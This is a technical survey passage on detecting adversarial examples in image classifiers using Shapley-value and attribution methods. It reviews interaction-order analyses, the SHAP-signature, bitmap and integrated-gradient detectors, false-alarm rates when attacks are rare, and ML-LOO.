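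Some adversarial examples may not fit this explanation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of trained weights without adding or removing features of the data. There is no reason to expect a bug's attributions to show a mixture of two classes, although they could be odd in some other way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* questions whether non-robust features are useful in general. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Their general usefulness matters less for detection, which only requires the attacked classifier to rely on them.

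### Splitting the Shapley value by subset size

The other explanation is about combinations of features. It comes from Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, a separate paper from the same group's work on baselines. They split each Shapley value by the number of features already present. The order-$m$ component is feature $i$'s mean marginal contribution over all subsets of exactly $m$ other features, and the Shapley value is the plain average of the $n$ components:

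$$\phi_i^{(m)}=\mathbb{E}_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\},\;|S|=m}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],\qquad \phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{m=0}^{n-1}\phi_i^{(m)}.$$

In the cat example, one ear alone produced most of the score. In this second example, three features work only together. Each one alone scores 0, any pair scores 0.1 and all three score 0.9. A feature therefore adds 0 if it arrives first, 0.1 if second and 0.8 if last. The table compares this game with the earlier one.

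| Feature | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ear in the cat example | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Each feature in the new game | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The components decrease as the order increases when features are redundant, and increase when features depend on one another. The last component always equals the leave-one-out score, $\phi_i^{(n-1)}=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$, because $N\setminus\{i\}$ is the only subset of $n-1$ features that excludes $i$.

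An attacker tries to fool the network by changing $v(N)$, the network's output for the whole image, which appears only in the last component. The other components change only if the perturbation also changes the output for partly masked images, which the attacker doesn't need it to do.

Suppose an attack on the new game lowers $v(N)$ from 0.9 to 0.3 and leaves every other value unchanged. Each leave-one-out score falls by 0.6, from 0.8 to 0.2, but each Shapley value falls by only 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.1. A detector can rescale its inputs to correct for the smaller fall, but the Shapley value also includes the natural variation of the other components. Suppose the three components vary independently across normal images, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, where 0.1 is for the leave-one-out score. The leave-one-out score then falls by six of its standard deviations. The Shapley value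 has a standard deviation of 0.145, so it falls by only 1.4 of them, which many normal images would match.

### Interactions among features

The components differ from one another only because features interact. Ren and colleagues define the order-$m$ interaction between features $i$ and $j$ as

$$I_{ij}^{(m)}=\mathbb{E}_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\},\;|S|=m}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr].$$

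This is how much the presence of $j$ raises the contribution of $i$ when $m$ other features are present. In the new game it is 0.1 with no other feature present and $0.9-0.1-0.1+0=0.7$ with one. Ren and colleagues prove that each component exceeds the one before it by the average interaction of that order, and here the components do rise by 0.1 and then 0.7. Adding up these steps gives

$$\phi_i^{(n-1)}=\phi_i^{(0)}+\sum_{k=0}^{n-2}\bar I_i^{(k)},\qquad \phi_i=\phi_i^{(0)}+\sum_{k=0}^{n-2}\frac{n-1-k}{n}\,\bar I_i^{(k)},$$

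where $\bar I_i^{(k)}$ is the average of $I_{ij}^{(k)}$ over all other features $j$. The leave-one-out score counts interactions of every order in full. The Shapley value counts them less and less as the order rises, until the highest order gets a weight of only $1/n$. If attacks mostly change high-order interactions, a detector should therefore do better with leave-one-out scores.

Ren and colleagues measured which orders attacks change. They tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of six image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, Wide-ResNet50-4, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also tested PointNet++, which classifies 3D shapes from the ModelNet10 dataset. The attacks were targeted and untargeted PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 32/255. To make results comparable, they matched the attacks in strength, so that an untargeted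 attack lowered the true class's raw score by about 8.

Ren and colleagues divided each image into a 16-by-16 grid and treated the 256 cells as players. They defined $v(S)$ as the log probability of the true class when the cells outside $S$ were set to their average over many images. For each interaction order, they estimated interactions from 200 random pairs of cells and 100 random subsets per pair.

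In the ordinary ResNet-18, interactions below order $0.5n$ decreased slightly under attack, while the average interaction at order $0.95n$ fell from 0.01 to −0.059. High-order interactions for the attacker's target class rose. Ren and colleagues also report each order's share of the total change in ResNet-18 for eleven orders. The table shows six of them.

| Order | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
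|---|---|---|
| $0.1n$ | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| $0.3n$ | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| $0.5n$ | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| $0.7n$ | 6.6% | 10.0% |
| $0.9n$ | 21.9% | 14.4% |
| $0.95n$ | 38.3% | 16.0% |

The pattern held with masked cells set to zero instead of the average, and for both weak and strong attacks. Raising the number of PGD steps from 4 to 32 increased the change at order $0.95n$ from 0.23 to 0.61 and the change at order $0.7n$ from 0.05 to 0.15.

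Part of this result follows from how the measurement works. At order $0.1n$, about nine tenths of the cells are masked, and most of the perturbation is masked with them. Ren and colleagues argue that high orders are more sensitive because larger subsets carry more of the perturbation. They support this with a proof that uses a different value function, the uncertainty of the classification. But the same masking makes any perturbation spread over the image hard to detect at low orders. The adversarially trained network is a useful control because the masking is the same, yet the change is spread much more evenly across orders. So the concentration at high orders is at least partly a property of ordinary networks. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to adversarial training, which they think teaches networks more small local patterns specific to one class.

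High-order interactions dominate the change in leave-one-out scores, but not the change in the network's output. In the formula for the whole output, an interaction of order $m$ has a weight proportional to $n-1-m$, which falls as the order rises. When the reported shares are weighted this way, the five measured orders from $0.7n$ to $0.95n$ contribute about equally in the ordinary ResNet-18, and the largest contributions in the adversarially trained one come from orders $0.4n$ and $0.5n$.

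Another reason for caution is that Ren and colleagues' account of attacks omits the order-0 components. They leave these out because a single cell usually contributes little, but many small contributions can add up to a large one without any interaction, as they do in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model.

Taking the logarithm of a probability can also create interactions by itself. With two classes, for example, two cells might each add 3 to the true class's lead in raw score. Their effects on the raw score add, but the log probability goes from −0.693 with neither cell to −0.049 with one and −0.002 with both, an interaction of about −0.6. The experiments do not show how much of the measured change comes from using log probabilities and how much from the network's own layers.

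Averages over many images are not enough for detection, because individual normal and adversarial images could overlap heavily even when their averages differ by 0.069. However, Ren and colleagues report that high-order interactions separate the two groups better than the images' frequency content does. They also found that dropping random pixels, which removes high-order interactions, often restored the correct label.

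### Interactions inside the perturbation

In the games so far, the players are parts of the image. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, instead treat the attack as the game. In their first experiment, the players are the cells of an 8-by-8 grid, and the value of a subset is the size of the perturbation the attacker needs when only those cells may change. The Shapley value of a cell measures how much access to it reduces the size of that perturbation. An attack with no cells available is impossible, so they surround the image with a border that the attacker may always change.

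They compared a Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack with a BIM $L_\infty$ attack on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 across four datasets of objects, birds, dogs and faces. They measured the similarity of two maps by rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 and dividing the sum of the cell-by-cell minima by the sum of the maxima, so identical maps score 1. The two attacks' attribution maps had average scores between 0.68 and 0.76, while maps of the perturbations' size averaged between 0.47 and 0.67. On one portrait, the $L_\infty$ perturbation covered the whole picture evenly, yet its attributions concentrated on the face. The size of the perturbation in a region is therefore a poor guide to how much that region matters to the attack. Each average covers only ten images, so the scores are rough.

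In the second experiment, the players are pixels of a finished $L_2$ perturbation, and the value is the target class's raw score minus the true class's. Wang and colleagues group pixels that interact strongly into components. To save computation, they cut each pixel's change into many equal slices and use gradients instead of separate runs. With many slices, the result approaches the Aumann-Shapley value that integrated gradients also estimates, rather than the ordinary Shapley value they set out to compute.

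The results bear on the idea that adversarial images mix two classes. In ordinary ResNets, between 32% and 63% of the components mainly lowered the true class's score, and the rest mainly raised the target's. Targeted attacks therefore both remove evidence for the true class and add evidence for the target. However, the components did not correspond to recognisable objects or parts. One covered a woman's neck, some of her hair and several unrelated patches. If attributions do mix two classes, a person is unlikely to see recognisable parts of both, such as wheels and whiskers.

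Adversarial training raised the share of components lying mainly on the pictured object from 56–69% to 79–90%. In every network tested, it also raised the share of components that mainly lowered the true class's score. A detector that learned its signatures from an ordinary network may therefore need retraining if developers later make the classifier more robust.

Interactions also seem to affect whether an adversarial example built on one network fools another. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) used ImageNet images to generate perturbations of equal $L_2$ size on two ResNets and two DenseNets. They then tested each ResNet's perturbations on the DenseNets, and each DenseNet's on the ResNets. Perturbations whose units had a higher average interaction on the source network tended to have less effect on the target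 network.

They obtained this average without going through every pair. It equals

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})-v(\{i\})+v(\varnothing)\bigr],$$

which is the gap between a unit's last and first components, divided by $n-1$. For the three-feature game above, the result is $(0.8-0)/2=0.4$, the mean of the two interactions, 0.1 and 0.7.

Wang and colleagues attribute the correlation between interactions and transfer to overfitting. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an attack with many steps produces larger interactions than a single step of comparable size. A perturbation with large interactions relies on a pattern that works only when complete, and another network may not respond to that pattern. They calculated the correlation from averages over all test images, with one point for each attack setting, so it does not show that interactions predict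 transfer for a single image.

If the correlation carries over to detection, black-box attacks would be harder to detect than the attackers' limited knowledge suggests. An adversarial example that transfers well would have weak interactions and perhaps less of the signal that leave-one-out scores pick up. This is a conjecture, because interactions between parts of a perturbation differ from interactions between parts of an image, and the experiments did not include a detector.

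### Attributions that change while the prediction stays

Attributions can look unusual even without an attack. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels in 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. The labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. This was true of all three attribution methods they tested: plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. Perturbations designed to disturb the attributions changed them much more than random noise did.

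Random noise mostly changed the attribution maps locally. Ghorbani and colleagues note that the maps kept their overall shape, so a detector that groups pixels into larger regions may be less affected than one that uses individual pixels. Attributions were also more stable for CIFAR-10 images than for the larger ImageNet ones, and integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

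The researchers argue that the methods correctly describe how the network responds at each point, but that this response changes abruptly. They also compared the directions in which attributions and the class score change fastest for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and concluded that the two can be at right angles. A large shift in attributions is therefore not evidence that the prediction has changed at all.

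None of these experiments tested exact Shapley values, and a small example shows they can behave differently. Let a network output the larger of two features, $f(x)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$. Changing the input from $(1.00,\,0.99)$ to $(0.99,\,1.00)$ leaves the output at 1.00. The attributions for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are as follows.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
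| Integrated gradients | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 |

The first three methods give all the credit to whichever feature is slightly larger. The Shapley value also takes into account that the other feature would have done nearly as well alone. In general, if a perturbation changes each $v(S)$ by at most $\eta$, it changes each Shapley value by at most $2\eta$, because a Shapley value is an average of differences between two values of $v$. However, a stable prediction guarantees only that $v(N)$ is stable, and the outputs for masked images may still change.

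DeepExplainer inherits the instability of the rules it uses, although averaging over many background images probably smooths some of it. For a linear final layer like the one Fidel and colleagues explain, the attributions for raw scores jump only if the activations do.

Tests of detectors therefore need to include normal images with harmless noise, a control that is easy to leave out. A detector tested only on clean and attacked images may have learned to recognise any kind of disturbance, and would then raise false alarms on grainy or heavily compressed photographs.

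### Attacks that leave attributions looking normal

Conversely, a prediction can in principle change without any attribution looking unusual. In the 784-pixel linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attack raises the score by 3.92 but moves the average pixel's attribution by only 0.005. If attributions vary more than that between normal images, no single one stands out. Only their sum changes much, and that sum is the score, which the operator could read without computing attributions.

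Efficiency does not help here because it fixes only the sum of the attributions, not how that sum is divided among the neurons. An attack that raises the "cat" score could raise it through the same neurons, in the same proportions, as a real cat does. If all 64 activations in the layer that Fidel and colleagues explain match those of a normal cat photograph, the 640 attributions match too, and a detector that uses only the attributions cannot tell the two images apart.

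## Detectors trained on labelled attribution signatures

Standard attacks don't try to keep the attributions looking normal, though an attacker may be able to. A defender can run these attacks on the classifier, collect attribution signatures for attacked and untouched images, and train a second model on the labelled signatures to tell the two groups apart. Fidel and colleagues reached AUCs of about 0.97 this way, and Saito and Wang reached accuracies above 99%. These results may owe less to Shapley values than they appear to, and they don't show that a detector would be usable where attacks are rare.

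### Building the training set

Fidel and colleagues generate their adversarial examples in a loop. Each pass picks at random:

- a normal image
- an attack method, such as FGSM, BIM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner
- a distance measure
- settings for the attack, such as its budget and number of steps
- a target class other than the true one

The program runs the attack and stores the result if the attack succeeds. Varying the settings produces many kinds of perturbation, which should help the detector recognise new ones.

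They did this for ResNet-56, a 56-layer network that labels 93.39% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and for a small convolutional network that labels 99.25% of the MNIST test images correctly. DeepExplainer then produces the 640-number signatures for CIFAR-10. The MNIST signatures have 1,280 numbers because that network's penultimate layer has 128 neurons.

| Dataset | Normal, training | Adversarial, training | Normal, test | Adversarial, test |
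|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19,463 | 10,134 | 9,339 | 7,995 |
| MNIST | 27,239 | 26,500 | 9,910 | 9,679 |

The detector is an ordinary network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 16 neurons. It outputs a number between 0 (normal) and 1 (adversarial). For CIFAR-10 it has about 199,000 parameters but fewer than 30,000 training signatures, so it could easily memorise its training set. To limit memorisation, Fidel and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the training signatures and stop training once the error on that fifth has not fallen for 20 passes through the data.

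### Results on known attacks

When the test set contained the same attacks and settings as the training set, the AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST.

This test was probably easier than real use. It included 9,339 normal CIFAR-10 images, which is exactly how many of the full test set's 10,000 images a classifier with 93.39% accuracy gets right. Fidel and colleagues don't explain the number, but they probably left out the images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. A deployed detector would receive those images too. Their signatures may well look odd, because the network has mistaken one class for another, and the detector would then raise more false alarms than it did in the test.

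The overall AUC can also hide an attack that the detector mostly misses, and an attacker who discovers that attack can use it every time. Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the detection rates of Fidel's detector as running from 12.6% to 100%, depending on the dataset and the attack, with most above 90%. The overall AUC can be high despite a rate of 12.6% because it is an average of the AUCs for the separate attacks, weighted by their number of test images. If one attack supplies 3% of the adversarial images and the detector does no better than chance on it, but has an AUC of 0.98 on all the others, the overall AUC is $0.97\times0.98+0.03\times0.5$, or about 0.966.

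### Attacks left out of training

A detector trained on labelled attacks might recognise only those attacks. To test this, Fidel and colleagues removed each combination of attack method and distance from the training set in turn, trained a new detector on the rest, and tested it on the removed combination. The overall AUC was 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST, almost the same as for known attacks. The two experiments used different detectors and a different mix of test images, so the slight rise on MNIST doesn't show that knowing less about an attack helps.

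This is good evidence that the detector does more than memorise individual attacks, but the removed attacks were often similar to the remaining ones. If PGD with the $L_2$ distance is missing from the training set, PGD with the $L_\infty$ distance can still be there, along with BIM, which works in nearly the same way. A harder test would remove every attack that takes repeated gradient steps of this kind and train only on attacks of a different design. Even that test would not cover attacks designed to fool the detector as well as the classifier. Fidel and colleagues expect such attacks to be difficult to build because, they write, the SHAP computation is not differentiable.

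Fidel and colleagues recommend that operators keep adding newly discovered attacks to the training set, as antivirus companies do with their lists of known malware. Operators would also have to rebuild the detector whenever they retrain the classifier, because the same neuron may respond to different patterns after retraining, which makes the old signatures meaningless. Fidel and colleagues leave it to later work to determine whether a detector can transfer between classifiers.

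### What SHAP adds to the raw activations

If the explained outputs are raw class scores, the linear-layer formula gives the value of neuron $i$ for class $j$ in the CIFAR-10 signature as

$$\phi_{ij}=w_{ij}(a_i-\mu_i),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is a fixed weight and $\mu_i$ the mean activation, so the 64 activations $a_i$ determine all 640 values.

The detector's first layer makes the overlap between the two even closer. Each unit in that layer multiplies the signature by trainable weights $u_{ij}$ and adds up the results:

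$$\sum_{i,j}u_{ij}\phi_{ij}=\sum_i\Bigl(\sum_j u_{ij}w_{ij}\Bigr)(a_i-\mu_i).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so a detector with 64 inputs and the same hidden layers could compute exactly the same function from the raw activations. The SHAP detector could likewise compute any function that the raw-activation detector can, as long as every neuron has a non-zero weight for at least one class. The SHAP detector needs ten times as many weights in its first layer, 163,840 instead of 16,384.

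The two versions can still train differently. In plain gradient descent, one step on the SHAP signature changes the combined weight on neuron $i$ by $\sum_j w_{ij}^2$ times as much as the same step on the activations. With two classes, a neuron with weights of 2 and −1 gets a factor of 5, while one with weights of 0.2 and −0.1 gets 0.05. So the detector learns fastest from the neurons that the classifier relies on most, which may not be the ones that reveal an attack. Fidel and colleagues trained with AdaBound, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the effect in their detector was probably smaller.

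The paper doesn't specify whether the Shapley values explain raw scores or probabilities. The linear formula fails for probabilities, but if the background set is fixed, the values still depend only on the activations and the classifier's fixed weights, so even then the signature adds no information beyond the activations.

This argument rests on the formulas. To see how much it matters in practice, one could train the same detector on the 64 activations and on the 640 SHAP values, with the same images and attacks, and compare the ROC curves. Fidel and colleagues did not run this comparison, but their overview of earlier work includes a detector by Jan Metzen and colleagues that uses activations from inside the network. Its accuracy averaged 0.87 when the training and test attacks were the same, and was much lower when they differed. The 0.87 is not directly comparable with the 0.97, because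 the first is an accuracy and the second an AUC, and the classifiers and attacks also differed.

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) describes one group that trained detectors on SHAP values and another that used penultimate-layer features directly, without needing labelled attacks. Both kinds of input can therefore support a detector for medical images, but these were separate projects with different designs, so their results don't show which input works better.

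### Bitmaps of critical neurons

The argument about the linear layer applies only to the last step of the network. Earlier layers affect the output through many non-linear units, so attributions for their neurons could be much harder to learn from the activations alone. Lin and Yu (2023), in *DeepSHAP Summary for Adversarial Example Detection*, therefore computed DeepSHAP values for the classifier's neurons layer by layer. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, detection became more accurate as they included more layers.

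More layers also mean a much longer signature. Lin and Yu shorten it by using the SHAP values to select "critical" neurons and giving the detector only a bitmap, with a 1 for each critical neuron and a 0 for every other. For simplicity, suppose the rule selects the two neurons with the highest values. If five neurons have values of 0.9, 0.1, −0.4, 0.6 and 0, the bitmap is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. An attack that lowers the first value to 0.2 and raises the last to 0.5 changes the bitmap to 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. If the first value falls only to 0.7, the bitmap stays the same, so small fluctuations don't affect the detector's input unless a neuron is close to the cut-off.

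Lin and Yu found that the bitmap gave better accuracy than the SHAP values of one or several layers, and accuracy comparable to the values of all layers, with much less computation. They describe the results as preliminary in their abstract, which gives no figures. The comparison with all layers is more informative because it suggests that detection depends mainly on which neurons matter and doesn't require their exact SHAP values. The advantage over fewer layers could simply come from the bitmap covering more of the network.

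The detector itself becomes smaller and faster, but the total computation falls by less, because DeepSHAP still has to run on every new image to identify the critical neurons. Each run takes a forward and backward pass for every background image.

*DeepSHAP Summary for Adversarial Example Detection*, a master's thesis by Lin (2023), describes a variant that avoids this extra computation. The variant combines the critical neurons of many images into a "decision graph" of the neurons that generally influence the classification, and gives the detector those neurons' activations. Once the graph exists, a new image needs only an ordinary run of the classifier. Lin tested the thesis's methods on three datasets and describes this one as lightweight yet effective, including against attacks missing from the training set.

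This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing activations against SHAP values, and it fits the view that a detector doesn't need to compute attributions for each image. But the neurons were still chosen using SHAP, so it doesn't settle the question. A control with randomly chosen neurons, or the most active ones, would show whether choosing them with SHAP helps.

### Attributions for pixels

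Saito and Wang attribute the decision to the pixels of the image instead. They compute integrated gradients, which approximate the Aumann-Shapley value, for Inception-V3, an ImageNet image classifier. The model's usual input is 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, so a signature at that size has 268,203 numbers.

The dataset contained 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, with 20% held out for testing. Two simple detectors were trained on the rest. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the attributions to a probability, while a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. All the attacks were versions of BIM. One aimed for any wrong class, another for a random class, and the last for the class the network ranked second.

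| BIM attack | Attack success | Logistic regression accuracy | Random forest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 99.13% | 99.16% | 99.81% |
| Targeted, random class | 98.41% | 98.96% | 99.83% |
| Targeted, second-ranked class | 99.87% | 99.17% | 99.87% |

If the test for each attack covered 2,000 pairs, an accuracy of 99.87% means about five errors in 4,000 images. This is far better than the results on CIFAR-10, but the test was narrower. It included only BIM attacks, none of which were designed to evade the detectors.

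The perturbations may also have been large. In Saito and Wang's formula, each step moves every pixel by $\varepsilon=0.1$, and nothing limits the total change. They state neither the number of steps nor the scale of the pixel values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a single step is about 25 of the usual 255 brightness levels, three times the size of the random noise that Ghorbani and colleagues used to disturb attribution maps. A random forest trained on the raw pixels might have detected such perturbations just as well, but Saito and Wang did not test one.

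The detector may respond to the perturbation itself, whether or not it fools the classifier. The untargeted attack's reported failure rate was 0.87%, which would be about 17 of the 2,000 attacked test images. The random forest made only about eight errors on this attack. If the failed attempts stayed in the test set with the label "adversarial", it must have flagged at least nine of them, although the classifier's prediction had not changed. An operator might find warnings about failed attacks useful, but a detector that works this way could also flag photographs with harmless noise.

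Saito and Wang explain their result differently. They observed that attributions were larger for clean images than for attacked ones, and concluded that the network can't provide enough "evidence" for its decisions on adversarial examples. In their example, the network recognised an elephant with 99.00% confidence and, after the attack, called it a ping-pong ball with 99.21% confidence. If the attributions explain these probabilities, the conclusion is hard to accept. Integrated gradients add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, so both sets of attributions should add up to roughly 0.99 unless the baseline image already resembled one of the two classes. Smaller values with the same total would mean that positive and negative attributions cancel each other less, not that the network lacks evidence. If the attributions explain raw scores, the totals can differ, but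 then a detector might do nearly as well with the scores alone.

Pixel attributions did less well in tests on a simulated drone. Hickling and colleagues trained a network to steer the drone around obstacles using images that record the distance to each point in view. A BIM attack on these images reduced the share of obstacle courses that the drone completed from 97% to 35%. A convolutional network trained on the DeepSHAP values of the pixels detected the attack with 80% accuracy. The researchers then trained an LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences, on the DeepSHAP values of a hidden layer over ten time steps. It reached 91% accuracy and was fast enough to run during flight. Since they changed both the layer and the number of time steps, it's unclear which change helped.

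### False alarms when attacks are rare

In all these tests, the share of adversarial inputs was far higher than an ordinary service is likely to receive, and when attacks are rare, false alarms far outnumber real ones. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a hypothetical detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would raise 5,085 alarms per 100,000 inputs, and only 90 of them (about 1.8%) would be real.

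On Fidel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test set, where 46% of the images are adversarial, about 94% of the same detector's alarms would be real, a share known as precision. Fidel and colleagues also report the area under the curve of precision against true-positive rate, which is 0.958 for CIFAR-10 and 0.961 for MNIST. These values hold only for the mix of images in the test and would be much lower for a service that is rarely attacked.

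If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, the precision is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. For half the alarms to be real at one attack per 1,000 inputs and a true-positive rate of 90%, the false-positive rate has to fall from 5% to 0.09%. The operator can lower it by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more attacks.

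How many more can't be calculated from an AUC of 0.966 alone. As a rough guide, the last two columns of the table show what happens as the threshold rises if the detector's scores for normal and adversarial inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give that AUC. The third column shows the precision if the true-positive rate stayed at 90%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 inputs | Precision if 90% of attacks are still caught | Attacks caught, bell-curve detector | Precision, bell-curve detector |
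|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% | 83% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% | 60% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% | 31% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% | 13% | 56% |

Real score distributions may have other shapes, so a developer has to measure the true-positive rate at these low false-positive rates, which takes many normal inputs. If 3,000 of them produce no false alarms, the operator can be about 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000, three times as many as either of Fidel and colleagues' test sets contains. Saito and Wang's best result had about five errors. Even if all of them were missed attacks, so that none of the 2,000 clean images raised a false alarm, the false-positive rate could still be 0.15%, or 150 false alarms for every 100 attacks. The normal inputs should also come from the service that will use the detector, because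 a threshold set on tidy benchmark images may be too low for blurred or compressed ones.

The precision also limits how the operator can respond to an alarm. At 1.8%, automatically rejecting every flagged input would turn away about 55 legitimate inputs for each attack stopped. It is more realistic to ask for a second photograph or send the input to a slower, more robust classifier. People could review a small number of alarms, but at one minute each, a reviewer would spend about 85 hours on the 5,085 alarms to find 90 attacks.

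A second detector could check the inputs that the first one flags. If both had the rates in the example and made their errors independently, they would both flag 81 attacks and about 250 normal inputs, which raises the precision to 24%. Two detectors that use the same activations would probably wrongly flag many of the same unusual photographs, so the improvement would be smaller.

Detection errors matter even more in systems that make many decisions a second. If the 91% accuracy of Hickling and colleagues' detector meant that it flagged 9% of normal time steps, a drone making ten decisions a second would get nearly one false alarm a second. The drone could wait for several alarms in a row before braking or landing, but that would give an attack more time to steer it into an obstacle.

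## Detectors that measure the spread of attributions or learn only from normal inputs

Fidel and colleagues' detector needs thousands of labelled adversarial examples to learn to recognise unusual attributions. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposes a simpler test, which measures the spread of an image's attributions and flags the image if the spread is too wide. The test is based on the observation that leave-one-out scores vary more across the pixels of an attacked image than across those of a normal one. The simplest version needs no adversarial examples, but it fails when an attack makes the classifier very confident, and the version that handles such attacks needs labelled adversarial examples.

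### The spread of leave-one-out scores

The simple, one-layer version works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the image $x$ and record the predicted class $c$ and its probability $f(x)_c$.
2. Set feature $i$ to zero, run the classifier on the masked image $x_{(i)}$, and record the fall in probability, $\phi_i=f(x)_c-f(x_{(i)})_c$.
3. Repeat this for every feature. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the whole procedure takes 3,073 runs.
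4. Compute the interquartile range (IQR), which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.
5. Flag the image if the IQR exceeds a threshold.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{IQR}(\phi)=Q(0.75)-Q(0.25),$$

where $Q(p)$ is the smallest number $\beta$ for which at least a share $p$ of the scores are no larger than $\beta$.

Take two images with eight features each, and sort their scores:

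| Image | Leave-one-out scores | IQR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Attacked | −0.20, −0.10, −0.05, 0.00, 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.25 |

The percentiles are the second and sixth scores, so a threshold of 0.1 flags only the attacked image. The normal image has one very important feature, which doesn't affect its IQR. The standard deviations, 0.10 and 0.16, are much closer together than the IQRs. Yang and colleagues also tried the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) on CIFAR-10. All three measures worked, but the IQR had the highest AUC on all three attacks they tested.

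An operator can set the threshold using only normal images. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the value that 5% of normal images exceed.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region near the boundary between two classes. A simpler partial explanation may be that probabilities near 0 or 1 change less when the raw scores change. With two classes, the probability $p$ depends on the difference between the two raw scores, and a small change $\Delta$ in that difference changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)\Delta$. If masking the pixels one by one changes the difference by amounts with an IQR of 0.2, the leave-one-out scores have an IQR of about 0.048 at a probability of 0.6 but only 0.002 at 0.99, even though the effect on the raw scores is the same in both cases.

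So the spread partly measures how unsure the classifier is. A Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa=0$ can stop as soon as the wrong class overtakes the right one, which leaves the classifier very unsure. A threshold on the probability itself needs one run of the classifier instead of 3,073 and might catch many of the same images, but Yang and colleagues did not compare against it.

Masking with zeros raises another doubt about the results on MNIST. About four fifths of the pixels in a typical digit are already zero, so masking them changes nothing. Both percentiles of a clean digit's attributions are therefore 0, and so is the IQR. An attack that turns the black background slightly grey can raise the IQR above 0, but so can harmless noise. The detector may therefore be responding to the grey background rather than to anything unusual about the network's decision. This probably doesn't explain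 all of the MNIST results, because the detector also did well against an attack that changes only some of the pixels.

### High-confidence adversarial examples

An attacker can avoid the unstable region by raising $\kappa$, the margin by which the wrong class must lead. With two classes and $\kappa=50$, $p(1-p)$ is about $2\times10^{-22}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, the wrong class's probability rounds to exactly 1, and masking one pixel is unlikely to change that. The leave-one-out scores are then all 0, so the attacked image has a smaller spread than most normal ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-layer version fails on such images.

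Their solution, the multi-layer version that gives ML-LOO its name, also measures the spread at neurons inside the network. If $f_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$, feature $i$ gets the score

$$\phi^{(n)}_i=f_n(x)-f_n(x_{(i)}).$$

This takes no extra runs, because every run on a masked image already computes these activations. Each neuron gives one IQR, and logistic regression combines them:

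$$s=b+\sum_n w_n\,\mathrm{IQR}\bigl(\phi^{(n)}\bigr),\qquad P(\text{adversarial})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

With two neurons whose weights are 3 and 2, and $b=-4$, an image with IQRs of 0.5 and 0.4 gets $s=-1.7$ and a probability of 15%. An image with IQRs of 1.2 and 0.9 gets $s=1.4$ and a probability of 80%.

Yang and colleagues expect the middle layers to show uncertainty that isn't visible in the output. An attacked image is almost identical to the original, and its activations move towards the wrong class only gradually from layer to layer. The middle-layer activations also haven't passed through the softmax function, so a confident output doesn't shrink their scores.

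The drawback is that the logistic regression needs labelled normal and adversarial images to learn its weights. Multi-layer ML-LOO is therefore a supervised detector, like Fidel and colleagues' detector, although it has only one weight for each neuron it uses.

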